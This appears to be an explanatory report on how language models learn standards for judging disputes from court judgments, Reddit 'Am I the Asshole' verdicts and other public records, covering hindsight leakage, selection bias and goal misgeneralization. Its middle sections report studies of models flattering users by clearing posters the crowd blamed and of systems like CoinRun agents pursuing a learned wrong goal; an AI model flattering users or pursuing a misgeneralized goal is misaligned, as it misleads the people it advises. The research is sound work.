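The simplest models counted words or short runs of words and learned a weight for each. Another used DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn the text into numbers for a similar classifier. Watson and colleagues also asked DeepSeek v3.1, a general-purpose language model, for a label, giving it either no examples or five. For comparison, two law PhD students who specialise in employment law made predictions from the same short texts.

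The researchers scored everyone by Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label. For the label "win", precision is the share of the model's "win" answers that are right, and recall is the share of actual wins that the model labels "win". The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either quantity is low. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the rare label "other" counts as much as each of the common ones. About 49% of the claims were losses, so a model that always answered "loss" would be right about half the time, but its Macro-F1 would be only 22 out of 100.

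The best model, which used runs of three words, scored 62.27. DeepSeek scored about 54 with examples and 47 without, and the experts scored about 51. (Watson and colleagues write that all their models beat the experts, but on their own figures DeepSeek without examples did not.)

The phrase-counting program had learned from 32,030 labelled claims how often each kind succeeds, while the experts had no such training set and were allowed about a minute and a half per claim. The result therefore does not show that the program understands employment law better than a specialist. In the earlier study by Xie and colleagues, where the task was to predict the result of whole cases, experts beat every model, scoring 67 against 56 for the best model on a version of F1 that gives common labels more weight.

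Watson and colleagues then checked whether hindsight in the texts gave away the results. At least one of the two experts thought it did in 289 of the 1,128 test claims, about a quarter. All but one of the standard classifiers did better on those claims than on the rest. The exception used only single words, so it could not recognise phrases.

To find the cues, the researchers had DeepSeek pick out any of the best model's 5,000 three-word phrases that plausibly revealed the result. It chose 200, including "claimant failed to" and "respondents failed to". The best model had given many of these 200 unusually heavy weights. Three experiments tested how much the phrases mattered.

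| What the model could use | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 outcome-revealing phrases | 56.07 |
| All phrases in training, but not the 200 in the test | 60.85 |
| No outcome-revealing phrases in training | 61.62 |

With 4% of the phrases, a model came within about six points of the full version and beat the experts. When the researchers took those phrases away from a model that had learned to use them, its score fell by 1.42 points, but a model that had never learned them scored only 0.65 points below the original. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use shortcuts when the text contains them, and that useful signal remains when researchers remove the shortcuts. They recommend that researchers keep using judgments but treat them as possibly contaminated and check them first.

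The second lesson is less certain because it depends on having found the shortcuts. A law professor and a PhD candidate checked a sample of 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the professor on only 53%, little better than a coin toss, so some revealing phrases probably stayed in the supposedly clean text. Some of the 200 phrases may also not be shortcuts. "Unauthorised deduction from" predicted a win, but it is also the normal start of the name for a common type of wage claim, which a worker could write on her claim form before anyone had decided the case.

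Some of the differences between the last three scores and the first are also stronger evidence than others. With 1,128 test claims, chance could move a score near 62 by about three points either way. Comparing models on the same claims reduces that uncertainty, but a gap of 0.65 is still tiny. The score of 56.07 from 200 phrases is harder to attribute to chance. Deleting phrases also cannot restore facts that the judge left out, so even a perfectly masked judgment remains one selective account of the dispute.

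### Predicting from documents written earlier

A more direct approach is to give a model only text written before the decision. The European Court of Human Rights makes this possible because it publishes documents about some pending cases, often years before judgment. Each contains the court's questions to the government and a summary of the applicant's complaint.

In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of model to predict whether the court would find a violation. The models read the facts section of the final judgment in one version of the task and the earlier document about the same case in the other. The table gives the range of the three models' Macro-F1 scores for each year of test cases, again out of 100.

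| Year of decision | Facts from the judgment | Document written earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 75–82 | 58–66 |
| 2017 | 78–84 | 64–66 |
| 2018 | 78–86 | 64–67 |
| 2019 | 79–92 | 60–65 |
| 2020 | 56–62 | 57–61 |

In four of the five years, the models did much worse without the judgment. In 2020 the advantage disappeared because the scores from judgments fell sharply. Medvedeva and colleagues found no explanation in the length of the cases, their vocabulary, the countries involved or the court's policies, and treated the year as an anomaly.

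Two models built on the BERT language model also lost their advantage over a simpler one that counted phrases. They beat it by 11 and 13 points on the 2019 judgments, but neither beat it on the earlier documents. Their advantage apparently came mostly from exploiting how the court had written up the facts.

Hindsight may explain only part of the gap. The earlier document gives only the applicant's side, whereas by the time of the judgment the court has also heard from the government and investigated. Some of the lost accuracy therefore reflects missing information that any fair decision would need. Length does not explain the simpler model's gap, which remained when the researchers trimmed the judgments to match the length of the earlier documents.

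Someone who asks a chatbot about a dispute at work is usually like an applicant, with only one side of the story and no findings. Medvedeva and colleagues also describe an older experiment, closer to a workplace grievance, in which researchers tried to predict whether an American bar association would investigate complaints about attorneys. A model given only the text of the complaint scored at most 52 on an F1 measure weighted by how common each result was. The score reached 70 only when the model also had the allegation codes that staff had assigned after reading the complaints.

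Private documents such as arbitrators' awards and HR outcome letters are also written after the decision, so a large archive of them would reproduce the hindsight problem. The complaint, the reply and the evidence would be more useful to developers than the decision alone, but they are usually more sensitive.

### Investor-state awards as a substitute

The one large body of public arbitration awards comes from investor-state arbitration, in which a foreign investor brings a claim against a government, usually under a treaty that protects investors, for instance against the seizure of property without compensation. Wolters Kluwer's *11th Annual EFILA Lecture* summarises a November 2025 lecture in which the law professor Maxi Scherer said there were more than 650 of these public awards and thought that was probably enough for models to predict outcomes. Awards in commercial arbitration usually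 stay confidential. Those disputes are mostly between companies over contracts, so the public investor-state awards may not be a good substitute for them.

Scherer was optimistic about AI in investor-state arbitration because cases raise the same legal issues repeatedly, and many depend on yes-or-no questions such as whether the tribunal has jurisdiction. Those reasons don't hold in commercial arbitration, where, Scherer said, "the legal issues are as diverse as a snowflake", and the governing law is equally diverse. Halis Kasap's *Can Artificial Intelligence (“AI”) Replace Human Arbitrators?* (2021) had already examined two prominent studies of court prediction and concluded that their models would not transfer readily to international commercial arbitration.

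The disputes are also different, because one party is a state or a public body and the claim often concerns its use of public power. Between 2013 and 2020, for example, many investors brought claims linked to changes in European renewable energy rules. A model trained on such awards could learn when a government must compensate an investor for changing the law, but it would learn much less about a late delivery or a business partner who hid a debt.

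The mix of cases that reach a decision may differ too. According to LatestLaws, the parties settled 33% of the cases that ended in 2025 at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, less than half the rate in the American Arbitration Association's employment cases. The investor-state tribunals upheld claims at least in part in 53% of disputes, rejected them in 31% and declined jurisdiction in 11%. Nothing suggests these rates would carry over to private contract disputes.

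The closest public match to confidential disputes is probably the cases that investors bring under a contract with a state. ICSID counts 175 of these up to the end of 2025, of which 146 have concluded. That is a small training set, and even these cases are only partly public. Enyo Law's *What ICSID 2025 statistics mean for investors and states* (2026) notes that ICSID's annual statistics include information that it leaves out of its case database for confidentiality reasons.

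A model that predicts public awards accurately may not predict confidential ones as well. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary, describes a deep-learning study that predicted investment arbitration outcomes with 86.7% accuracy, 14.6 points better than traditional machine learning. The summary lists the quality of the legal argument among the main predictors. If the researchers judged that quality from the finished awards, their model used information that wasn't available before the decision, much like the tribunal models. In any case, the result concerns investment disputes, not commercial ones. To show that public awards are a good proxy for confidential commercial awards, someone would have to train a model on the public ones and test it on the confidential ones, with the help of an institution that holds some.

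### A correct prediction can still be unfair

Every score above measures whether a model's answer matches what a court or tribunal decided. A model could correctly predict that the warehouse worker will lose, then wrongly conclude that her employer treated her fairly, and its score would not drop. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, raises a related worry that lawyers who rely on one system for predicting European human rights cases may base their strategy on something other than the legal merits.

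Watson and colleagues labelled a claim a "loss" if it failed on the evidence, if the worker filed it too late or withdrew it, or if the parties settled. This is reasonable for recording whether the tribunal ruled for the worker, but not for judging whether the complaint deserved a remedy. A worker who accepted £12,000 to drop a strong claim would count as having lost, just like one whose allegations the tribunal rejected. The data may contain few such claims, since the earlier cleaning removed the shortest decisions. Even so, using these labels to train a model to recognise which complaints deserve a remedy would train it to treat settled claims as deserving none.

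Chatbots also may not take the same shortcuts as these classifiers, since in pretraining "claimant failed to" is a phrase to predict like any other. The experiments show that judgments contain strong cues to the result and that models trained to name the result will use them. They don't show whether a chatbot's answers about fault depend on a judge's way of telling the story. Researchers could test this by writing two statements of facts from the same evidence, one in the style of a judge who believed the worker and one in the style of a judge who believed the employer, and asking the chatbot who was at fault in each.

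## What do models learn from disputes posted online?

Few of the quarrels that people describe to a chatbot would lead to a court judgment. No court decides whether a man should help pay for his brother's degree, and when an employer decides that a supervisor treated someone unfairly, the decision stays in a private file. But people write about such disputes online, where strangers tell them who was wrong. These posts are probably the largest public proxy for unpublished decisions about workplace quarrels, family money and informal grievances.

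Most of the research uses "Am I the Asshole", a forum on the discussion site Reddit where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Reddit's legal-advice forums cover disputes more like those a tribunal hears, such as ones over wages, rent or dismissal, and the Pile of Law collection includes posts from these forums. Members of the legal-advice forums don't vote on a verdict. A typical reply suggests what to do next, so a model could learn more from these posts about legal options than about fault.

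### How a post becomes a labelled example

Suppose the warehouse worker posts her story and asks whether she was wrong to report her supervisor. Other members reply with one of five standard verdicts: blame her, blame her supervisor, blame both, blame neither, or ask for more information. The verdict in the reply with the highest score, upvotes minus downvotes, becomes the official one. A researcher can then download her post, attach the verdict as a label and treat the pair as a question with a right answer.

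Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, started with 13,205 posts from October 2022 to March 2023. They dropped unpopular, very short and deleted posts, which left 10,826 posts and 476,183 comments. Researchers merge the verdicts in different ways. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) counts the poster as at fault when readers blame everyone. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, keep only the two most common verdicts, "you're at fault" and "you're not".

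An HR investigator with the same complaint would also interview the supervisor and check the rota before responding. The rota might show that he had cut everyone's hours that month, or only hers. HR investigations can be careless or biased towards the employer, but even a poor investigator normally asks the accused person for an explanation. The forum's label records only whom readers blamed after hearing her side.

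Researchers used forum verdicts as training data before chatbots became popular. Scruples, a dataset that Lourie, Le Bras and Choi released in 2020, pairs 32,000 posts with readers' judgments. It was one of the training sources for Delphi, a model that the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021 to answer everyday moral questions. *DailyDilemmas* (2024) uses forum material less directly. GPT-4 wrote its dilemmas from short descriptions of everyday actions in an earlier dataset drawn from several Reddit forums.

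### How often models clear a poster whom the crowd blamed

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models for sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user or flattery. The test used 2,000 posts in which the crowd had blamed the poster and 2,000 in which the crowd had cleared the poster. One poster had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted reply blamed the poster, but GPT-4o cleared them and called their intention to clean up "commendable". The models judged each post twice, once with a one-word verdict and once in their own words. Another model then decided whether each free-form answer implied that the poster had done anything wrong.

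| Model | Cleared a poster the crowd blamed, one-word verdict | The same, free answer | Blamed a poster the crowd cleared, one-word verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 26% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | 46% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 38% | 21% |
| Average of all eight | 44% | 40% | 25% |

On average, the models cleared about four in ten of the people whom the crowd had blamed. Gemini may look the least sycophantic only because it blamed people more readily, since it also blamed nearly half of the posters whom the crowd had cleared. GPT-4o tended to make the opposite error, clearing people whom the crowd had blamed, and agreed with the crowd slightly more often overall, in 72% of cases against Gemini's 68%.

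The test's even split between blamed and cleared posters is also artificial. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's collection, the crowd cleared 76.4% of posters and blamed 17%, so a program that cleared everyone would match about three-quarters of the verdicts.

Models differ from one another at least as much as they differ from the crowd. Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave seven older models the forum's five verdicts to choose from. PaLM 2 Bison blamed only the poster in 7.3% of cases, GPT-4 in 12.7% and Llama 2 7B in 79.2%. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4 scored 0.34 against the crowd, the best of the seven, and 0.85 against its own answers on a second run. Its verdicts were therefore fairly stable, but someone who took the same dispute to another model could easily have got a different verdict.

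Models' verdicts also depend on how the question is asked. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models on posts from early 2025. The models put sole blame on the poster in 38.2% of cases when they had to choose a verdict, but in only 9.2% when they received the story with no instructions. About a fifth of the replies without instructions gave no verdict. Cheng and colleagues found a much smaller difference between one-word and free answers, probably because they counted any admission of wrongdoing as blame. People who bring a quarrel to a chatbot rarely supply a list of permitted verdicts, so the 9.2% may be closer to what they encounter.

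### Hearing the same quarrel from both sides

A model that clears someone the crowd blamed might be flattering the user or applying a more lenient standard. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for this difference in *ELEPHANT*. They took 1,591 posts in which the crowd had cleared the writer, and used GPT-4o to retell each story from the other person's side. A model with a consistent standard should blame one of the two narrators. On average, the 11 models tested cleared both in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

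Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test with 1,000 pairs on four newer models, all of which now have successors. They compared the consumer apps with the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers and most researchers use.

| Model | Cleared both sides, API | Cleared both sides, consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
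| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

API tests would have made three of the four apps look far more consistent than they were. Klem and Peters suggest that hidden instructions in the apps may encourage warmth, but their study design can't identify the cause. They also suggest that DeepSeek's opposite result may partly reflect its development in China. That seems unlikely, since the same Chinese company runs both the app and the API.

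The two-sided test also has weaknesses. GPT-4o invents the second narrator's account, and the retelling can change the facts. In one pair, a 15-year-old complains that their mother went for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the mother's version, she had a "much-needed night" with coworkers. A reader could reasonably sympathise with each account, because the second adds a reason that the first left out. GPT-4o also had no way of knowing what a real mother might have added, such as that there was food in the fridge.

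A model could also clear both sides without flattering anyone, if it had learned that people who post on this forum are usually in the right. A model that cleared 76.4% of narrators at random would clear both sides in 58% of pairs, more than the 11 models' average of 48%. This doesn't show that the models work that way, only that the test can't easily distinguish sycophancy from a habit learned from one-sided posts.

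Measures of tone are even less reliable. *ELEPHANT* also scores whether a reply validates the poster, softens its criticism or accepts the poster's framing. For *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and colleagues had a model rewrite top-voted comments to engage more with the poster's point of view. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored as substantially more sycophantic. Klem and Peters had two people check the automated scoring. In the cases where the two agreed, they judged that 30% of replies accepted the poster's framing, while the automated scoring put the figure at 52%. A tactful HR letter that upheld a complaint against its reader might also score as sycophantic on such measures.

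### How the forum skews the examples

People choose whether to post, and Russo and colleagues warn that the forum over-represents those who are comfortable describing private conflicts in public. The forum operates in English and probably reflects Anglo-American norms. Few commenters state their age or gender, so nobody can say precisely whose standards the votes express. Fear that a manager might recognise the story probably keeps many serious workplace complaints off the forum, but this is an inference, since none of these studies compares posters with people who kept quiet.

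In their 2025 paper, Cheng and colleagues found that models judged posters differently depending on the gender of the partner mentioned. When the crowd had blamed a poster, models were more likely than average to agree if the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and they more often wrongly cleared the poster if it mentioned a husband or boyfriend. The crowd's verdicts already leaned this way, and the models exaggerated the pattern.

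Voting reduces a varied set of opinions to one. Russo and colleagues kept all 51,776 human judgments on 1,618 rewritten dilemmas and asked ten models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had. The models came close to the human split when nearly everyone agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, the share of GPT models' answers that approved of the poster's behaviour differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points. The models also cited a narrower range of values to justify their judgments. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, whereas the ten values people mentioned most made up 35.2% of the human total.

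The votes also don't reliably pick out good advice. Isley and colleagues showed 200 people pairs of replies that reached the same verdict. Some pairs set a top-voted human comment beside a more receptive rewrite of it, and the rewrites scored 1.5 points higher on a seven-point quality scale. The researchers had chosen comments that rewriting changed a lot, so the average gap across the forum is presumably smaller. Still, a model that learned to imitate the top-voted comments would learn to be harsher than these readers wanted.

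The effect of the missing second party is harder to test, because researchers almost never have the other person's account. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva came closest by changing how the same events were told. Small irrelevant edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as asking the same question again. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3%, and a first-person version without the forum's jargon changed 21.3%. Since retelling alone had this much effect, a real reply from the supervisor, with new facts in it, could have more. The models could have asked for that reply by answering "more information needed", but they seldom did.

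The forum's verdicts also leave out the remedy. The warehouse worker can't learn from "not at fault" whether to ask for her shifts back, a transfer or an apology. Written comments often contain practical advice. On a separate set of 3,027 open-ended personal questions, Cheng and colleagues found that 17% of human answers offered only ways of coping with or thinking about the problem, compared with 53% of the models' answers. But strangers usually suggest something the poster can do alone, such as ending a relationship. Forum threads rarely describe the kind of remedy an employer can provide, such as changing the supervisor's duties and checking a month later whether the arrangement is working.

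### Agreeing with the crowd and learning from it

Whether a model agrees with the forum does not establish whether it is right. One person asked whether it was wrong to expect pay from a brother's business while watching their sick mother. Forum users blamed the poster, while GPT-5 replied that nobody was at fault but that, without a policy on such leave, the brother had no obligation to pay. A comparison of verdicts would count this as a disagreement, although GPT-5 also told the poster not to expect the money. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue more generally that matching human judgments may be an inadequate test of moral competence.

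It is also uncertain how much the forum shaped the models' verdicts. Reddit announced agreements in 2024 that give Google and OpenAI access to its content, and Russo and colleagues describe language models as extensively trained on Reddit. Because models might have memorised posts, they discarded more than nine-tenths of their rewritten dilemmas, which still resembled the forum's content. But a developer with access to a post may not have trained on it, and a post used in training may not have affected how the model assigns fault. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's seven models probably shared much of their public training text, yet they blamed the poster at rates from about 6% to 79%, so something else must explain much of that range.

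*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did. Simple imitation of human replies would not explain this, but later training plausibly could. The *ELEPHANT* study, also by Cheng and colleagues, examined the paired answers that developers use for preference training. On 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The difference is small, but training can amplify a consistent preference.

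The same study contains the most direct evidence that human replies can change a model's behaviour. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on advice questions and forum posts, rewarding it for validating the user where human commenters had done so and for holding back where they had not. Before this training, the model validated blamed posters 58 percentage points more often than the commenters did. Afterwards, on posts not used in training, it validated them 3 points less often than the commenters did. The researchers deliberately fine-tuned a small model, and this mainly changed how it addressed people. Measuring what the forum contributes in pretraining would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the forum's posts and one without, and no such comparison is known.

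## How could missing decisions give a model the wrong values?

Judgments and forum posts both leave out most private decisions, but a gap in the training text does not necessarily cause a fault in the model. Statisticians know a good deal about when a partial sample misleads and when they can correct for it. AI researchers have shown, mostly in small experiments, how a system can learn the wrong goal from correct examples. Neither group was studying private disputes, so applying their results here is an inference.

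### What publication does to a sample

Suppose 800 of 1,000 disputes are ordinary and 200 are severe. If an ordinary dispute has a 1% chance of being published and a severe one has a 20% chance, the public set would hold about 8 ordinary disputes and 40 severe ones. Severe disputes would make up 83% of the public set, though they are only 20% of all disputes.

Someone who knows the publication rates can undo this by counting each published ordinary case 100 times and each published severe case 5 times, which brings back the original 800 and 200. The result is less precise, because eight cases now carry 80% of the weight. By a standard formula, the 48 weighted cases are worth only about 12 cases drawn at random. If ordinary disputes are never published, weighting can't help, because there are no ordinary cases to weight.

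The weights also assume that the eight ordinary cases are typical of the 800. If employers published only the disputes they won, a weight of 100 would turn eight employer victories into 800. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) formally states two requirements. Among cases that look alike in the data, chance alone must determine which ones we observe, and we must have a real chance of observing every kind of case. Private disputes probably fail both requirements. Parties settle for reasons the record omits, and some outcomes, such as a grievance that ended in an apology and a new rota, may have almost no published examples.

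### Outcomes that an earlier choice hides

Machine learning researchers call a version of this problem selective labels, where an earlier human decision determines whether anyone sees an outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail, the example Lakkaraju and colleagues used when they formalised the problem in 2017. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. A program trained on released defendants therefore has no direct evidence about the people judges thought too risky to release. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that medicine has an older name, verification bias, for a closely related problem. Doctors give the definitive test to only some patients, so a study of those patients can misstate how accurate a diagnosis is for everyone.

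In a dispute, the earlier decision is often to settle. A change in the rules could release an unpublished arbitration award, because the award exists, but it could not release the judgment a court would have given in a settled case, because nobody wrote one.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selective labels often fail even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, there are no released defendants of that kind to learn from. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) makes use of disagreement between decision-makers. Similar cases may go to people with different habits, so one person's choices reveal outcomes that another's would have hidden. But the paper describes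 the assumptions needed for an exact answer as too strong. They would be even harder to defend for arbitration, where the parties choose the provider and often the arbitrator.

### Heckman's correction

The economist James Heckman published the best-known correction in 1979. It allows for selection that depends partly on things the data don't show. Suppose the payout in a dispute is v = βx + u, where x stands for recorded facts such as wages, β for their effect, and u for everything else that moves the payout. The case becomes public if γw + e is above zero, where w stands for recorded facts that affect publication, γ for their effect, and e for everything else that affects it. If u and e tend to rise together, public cases have unusually high payouts even after one allows for x. When both follow a normal distribution and e has a standard deviation of 1, the average payout in public cases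 is:

βx + ρσλ

Here ρ is the correlation between u and e, σ is the standard deviation of u, and λ grows as publication becomes less likely. λ is about 1.4 for a case with a 20% chance of publication and about 2.7 for one with a 1% chance. If ρσ were £2,000, published payouts would be too high by about £2,800 in the severe disputes and £5,300 in the ordinary ones. Weighting the ordinary disputes by 100 and the severe ones by 5 would leave both errors in place. Heckman's method estimates the extra term and removes it.

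To work out λ, a researcher has to compare the public cases with the private ones. This doesn't require knowing the private payouts, but it does require a list of the private cases and some facts about each. Hylton and Kim (2023), in *Trial Selection and Estimating Damages Equations*, note that such data are rare outside fields like medical malpractice.

Hylton and Kim propose a workaround for researchers who have only the opinions of appeal courts. It assumes that a case reaches an appeal ruling only if the damages exceed the two sides' costs divided by the gap between their estimates of the plaintiff's chances. This is essentially Priest and Klein's condition for a trial, rearranged. Nobody can observe that threshold, so the method estimates it from clues such as the number of lawyers and the length of the opinion. Hylton and Kim tried this on 136 Louisiana appeals over wrongful deaths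 between 1901 and 1950. Before the correction, the families of white victims received about $4,006 more than the families of black victims with similar wages, jobs and dependants. The correction raised that gap to $6,152.

If the correction is right, the published awards understated the racial gap by about a third, a large error on a subject that a model should get right. But the correction assumes that both sides are equally well informed, an assumption that economists dispute. The estimates are also imprecise because they are based on 136 cases. Hylton and Kim regard the exercise largely as a proof of concept.

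### How little the public cases prove alone

Without such assumptions, a researcher can still calculate the lowest and highest possible win rates. Suppose the public sees 7% of disputes, and claimants win 40% of those. The 7% is close to Acas's figure for hearings, and the 40% is invented. These public wins make up 2.8% of all disputes. The true win rate is therefore 2.8% if every unseen claimant would have lost, and 95.8% (2.8% plus the unseen 93%) if every one would have won.

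The gap between those limits equals the share of disputes that nobody sees, so another decade of judgments at the same publication rate would not narrow it. If we assume that 20% to 60% of unseen claims would succeed, the range for the overall rate narrows to between about 21% and 59%. A random sample of the private cases would be better still. With 400 of them, and someone competent to judge who should have won, a researcher could estimate the overall rate to within about five percentage points.

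### From wrong estimates to wrong standards

A language model's answer depends on the details of the dispute it is given, rather than on one win rate applied to everybody. If it had learned the right response to ordinary disputes from the eight public examples, it wouldn't matter much that severe disputes outnumbered them five to one. The more serious danger is that the public cases don't establish what the right response is.

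Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game in which a player must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the trained program still dodged the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, and the program had learned to go right, which was easier. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. It is the best-studied problem related to value misgeneralization, the failure at issue here.

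Something similar can happen with language. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave ten examples of an arithmetic task to Gopher, an early language model from DeepMind. Each expression contained two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values before working out the answer. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" The prompt had told it to give the answer once all the values were known, but every example had included a question first, and the model followed the examples instead of the written rule.

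Value misgeneralization differs from giving a system the wrong target, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification. A developer who wants fairness but rewards a model for predicting tribunal rulings has misspecified the goal. Value misgeneralization could occur even if experts rewarded only fair answers, as long as the fair answer was also the legally correct one in every training case. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal version in which the same behaviour is best for two different goals throughout training, so the trained system may pursue either one afterwards. This ambiguity makes the failure possible but does not make it likely.

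In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A small number of private decisions might therefore help a lot, provided the competing standards give different answers in those cases. More tribunal rulings on ordinary disputes would not help, because the tribunal applied the legal standard to those as well. Variety also matters. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, the program kept treating one corner as its goal until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

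Changing how a system learns might also help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that training for the highest average score allows goal misgeneralization, because rare situations hardly affect the average. In theory, training to minimise the worst shortfall from the best possible result prevents it, and experiments in simple grid games partly supported this. To use this method for disputes, though, a developer would have to generate the missing kinds of case and know the best outcome of each, and the training data lacks that information.

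### Should a model learn its standards from the law?

In CoinRun, the designers knew they wanted the agent to reach the coin. But people disagree about what standard a model should apply to disputes, and some researchers would choose the public, legal one. For a model meant to apply the law, court judgments are the actual target rather than a proxy for it.

Nobody can write instructions that cover every situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI system's instructions to an employment contract. A worker paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her path, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need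 some way to consult norms outside their instructions, as people do.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think it would be impossible to build a community's particular norms into a machine, because norms vary so much with context. For example, nobody would care if a machine broke a vase while carrying boxes of urgent medical supplies. They say the missing terms can come from formal law and informal custom. Published judgments record the law well, but custom includes what a manager says to a worker who breaks a vase, which mostly stays private.

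Nay (2022) argues in *Law Informs Code* that democratically made law is the most legitimate available record of a society's values, and better than surveys, AI developers' opinions or people's labels for "ethical" situations. People can also check answers to legal questions, ultimately against a court opinion or, failing that, by asking legal experts. Nay accepts that law partly reflects who has held political power.

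In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey the research on this idea. They value law partly because real disputes test it, judges have to give reasons, and precedents fill in the details over time. By comparison, they say, OpenAI uses only a few short scenarios to explain the principle "uphold fairness" in the published rules for its models.

If Priest and Klein were right that trials cluster around the legal boundary, the selection of cases could even help a model learn where that boundary lies, because close cases are the most informative about it. They are less useful for learning how to handle disputes far from it. Precedent also builds up only through rulings, so there may be little of it on matters that nearly always settle.

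Kolt and colleagues treat obeying the law as a minimum because, they write, law often doesn't address important moral questions and covers only a small part of what a community values. A model might treat this minimum as the whole standard and dismiss a complaint about conduct that breaks an employer's rules but not the law.

Private decisions aren't necessarily fairer. An HR department works for the employer, and a settlement can favor the side that can wait longer. Private decisions also lack the democratic origin that Nay values in law. Records of them show what people decided and accepted, which is useful but partial evidence of what is fair. Below, "distortion" therefore means a departure from what a well-informed neutral person would recommend, not from private practice.

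### Four possible distortions

The evidence on public cases suggests four errors that a model might pick up. Each is a hypothesis with a testable prediction.

| Possible distortion | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Treating one side as entirely right | When the facts point to shared fault, the model divides responsibility about as often as experienced mediators do |
| Putting legal fault ahead of repairing the relationship | When two people must keep working together, the model recommends practical changes, even if nobody broke the law |
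| Suggesting remedies that are too large | The sums it suggests are close to actual settlements of comparable claims |
| Neglecting compromise | The model recommends negotiation or mediation about as often as neutral advisers who read the same facts |

Because courts usually have to pick a winner, a model could learn that every dispute has one. Judges do sometimes divide responsibility, for instance by reducing the damages of an injured person who was partly to blame, so the public record isn't uniform on this. The second hypothesis seems more plausible, because judgments contain little about how two people might go on working together.­

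The prediction about remedies could be wrong in either direction. In Hylton and Kim's model, published appeals over-represent large claims. But most of the New York judgments awarded nothing and a few awarded very large sums, so an AI model might suggest too much money if it learned mainly from successful claims, or too little if it learned from every judgment.

A model's attitude to compromise is also hard to predict. Settlements leave little public text, but official guidance, such as Acas's, encourages people to settle. An assistant trained to be agreeable might also recommend compromise to someone who should stand firm.

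A model could fail one of these tests for reasons unrelated to missing decisions. As with forum posts, finding the cause would require training models with and without the records. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) provides a usable design. The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on matched data, adding a set of documents at different stages or not at all, and then gave every model the same later training. Private dispute records could replace those documents. If the models gave the same advice with and without the records, the missing decisions would not be the cause.

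### Do a model's values come from this text at all?

The argument so far depends on pretraining affecting a model's values. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes and then questions the common view that pretraining teaches models facts and associations, not values. On that view, developers supply the values later through written principles, example answers and preference training. If that view is right, a model might know little about how HR departments resolve grievances and still aim to be fair.

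*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for this objection. They fine-tuned four open models and repeatedly tested them with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. Fine-tuning on a collection of real chatbot conversations made one model 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, and nearly all the change came in the first tenth of training. A different collection barely affected its neutrality but made it more supportive of immigration. Preference training then changed little, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values.

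These results give more support to example answers than to preference training as a source of a model's values. They don't rule out an effect of pretraining, which Bhatia and colleagues deliberately did not study. The neutral answers in the chatbot conversations came from GPT-3.5, so fine-tuning on them may pass on values from that older model's pretraining.

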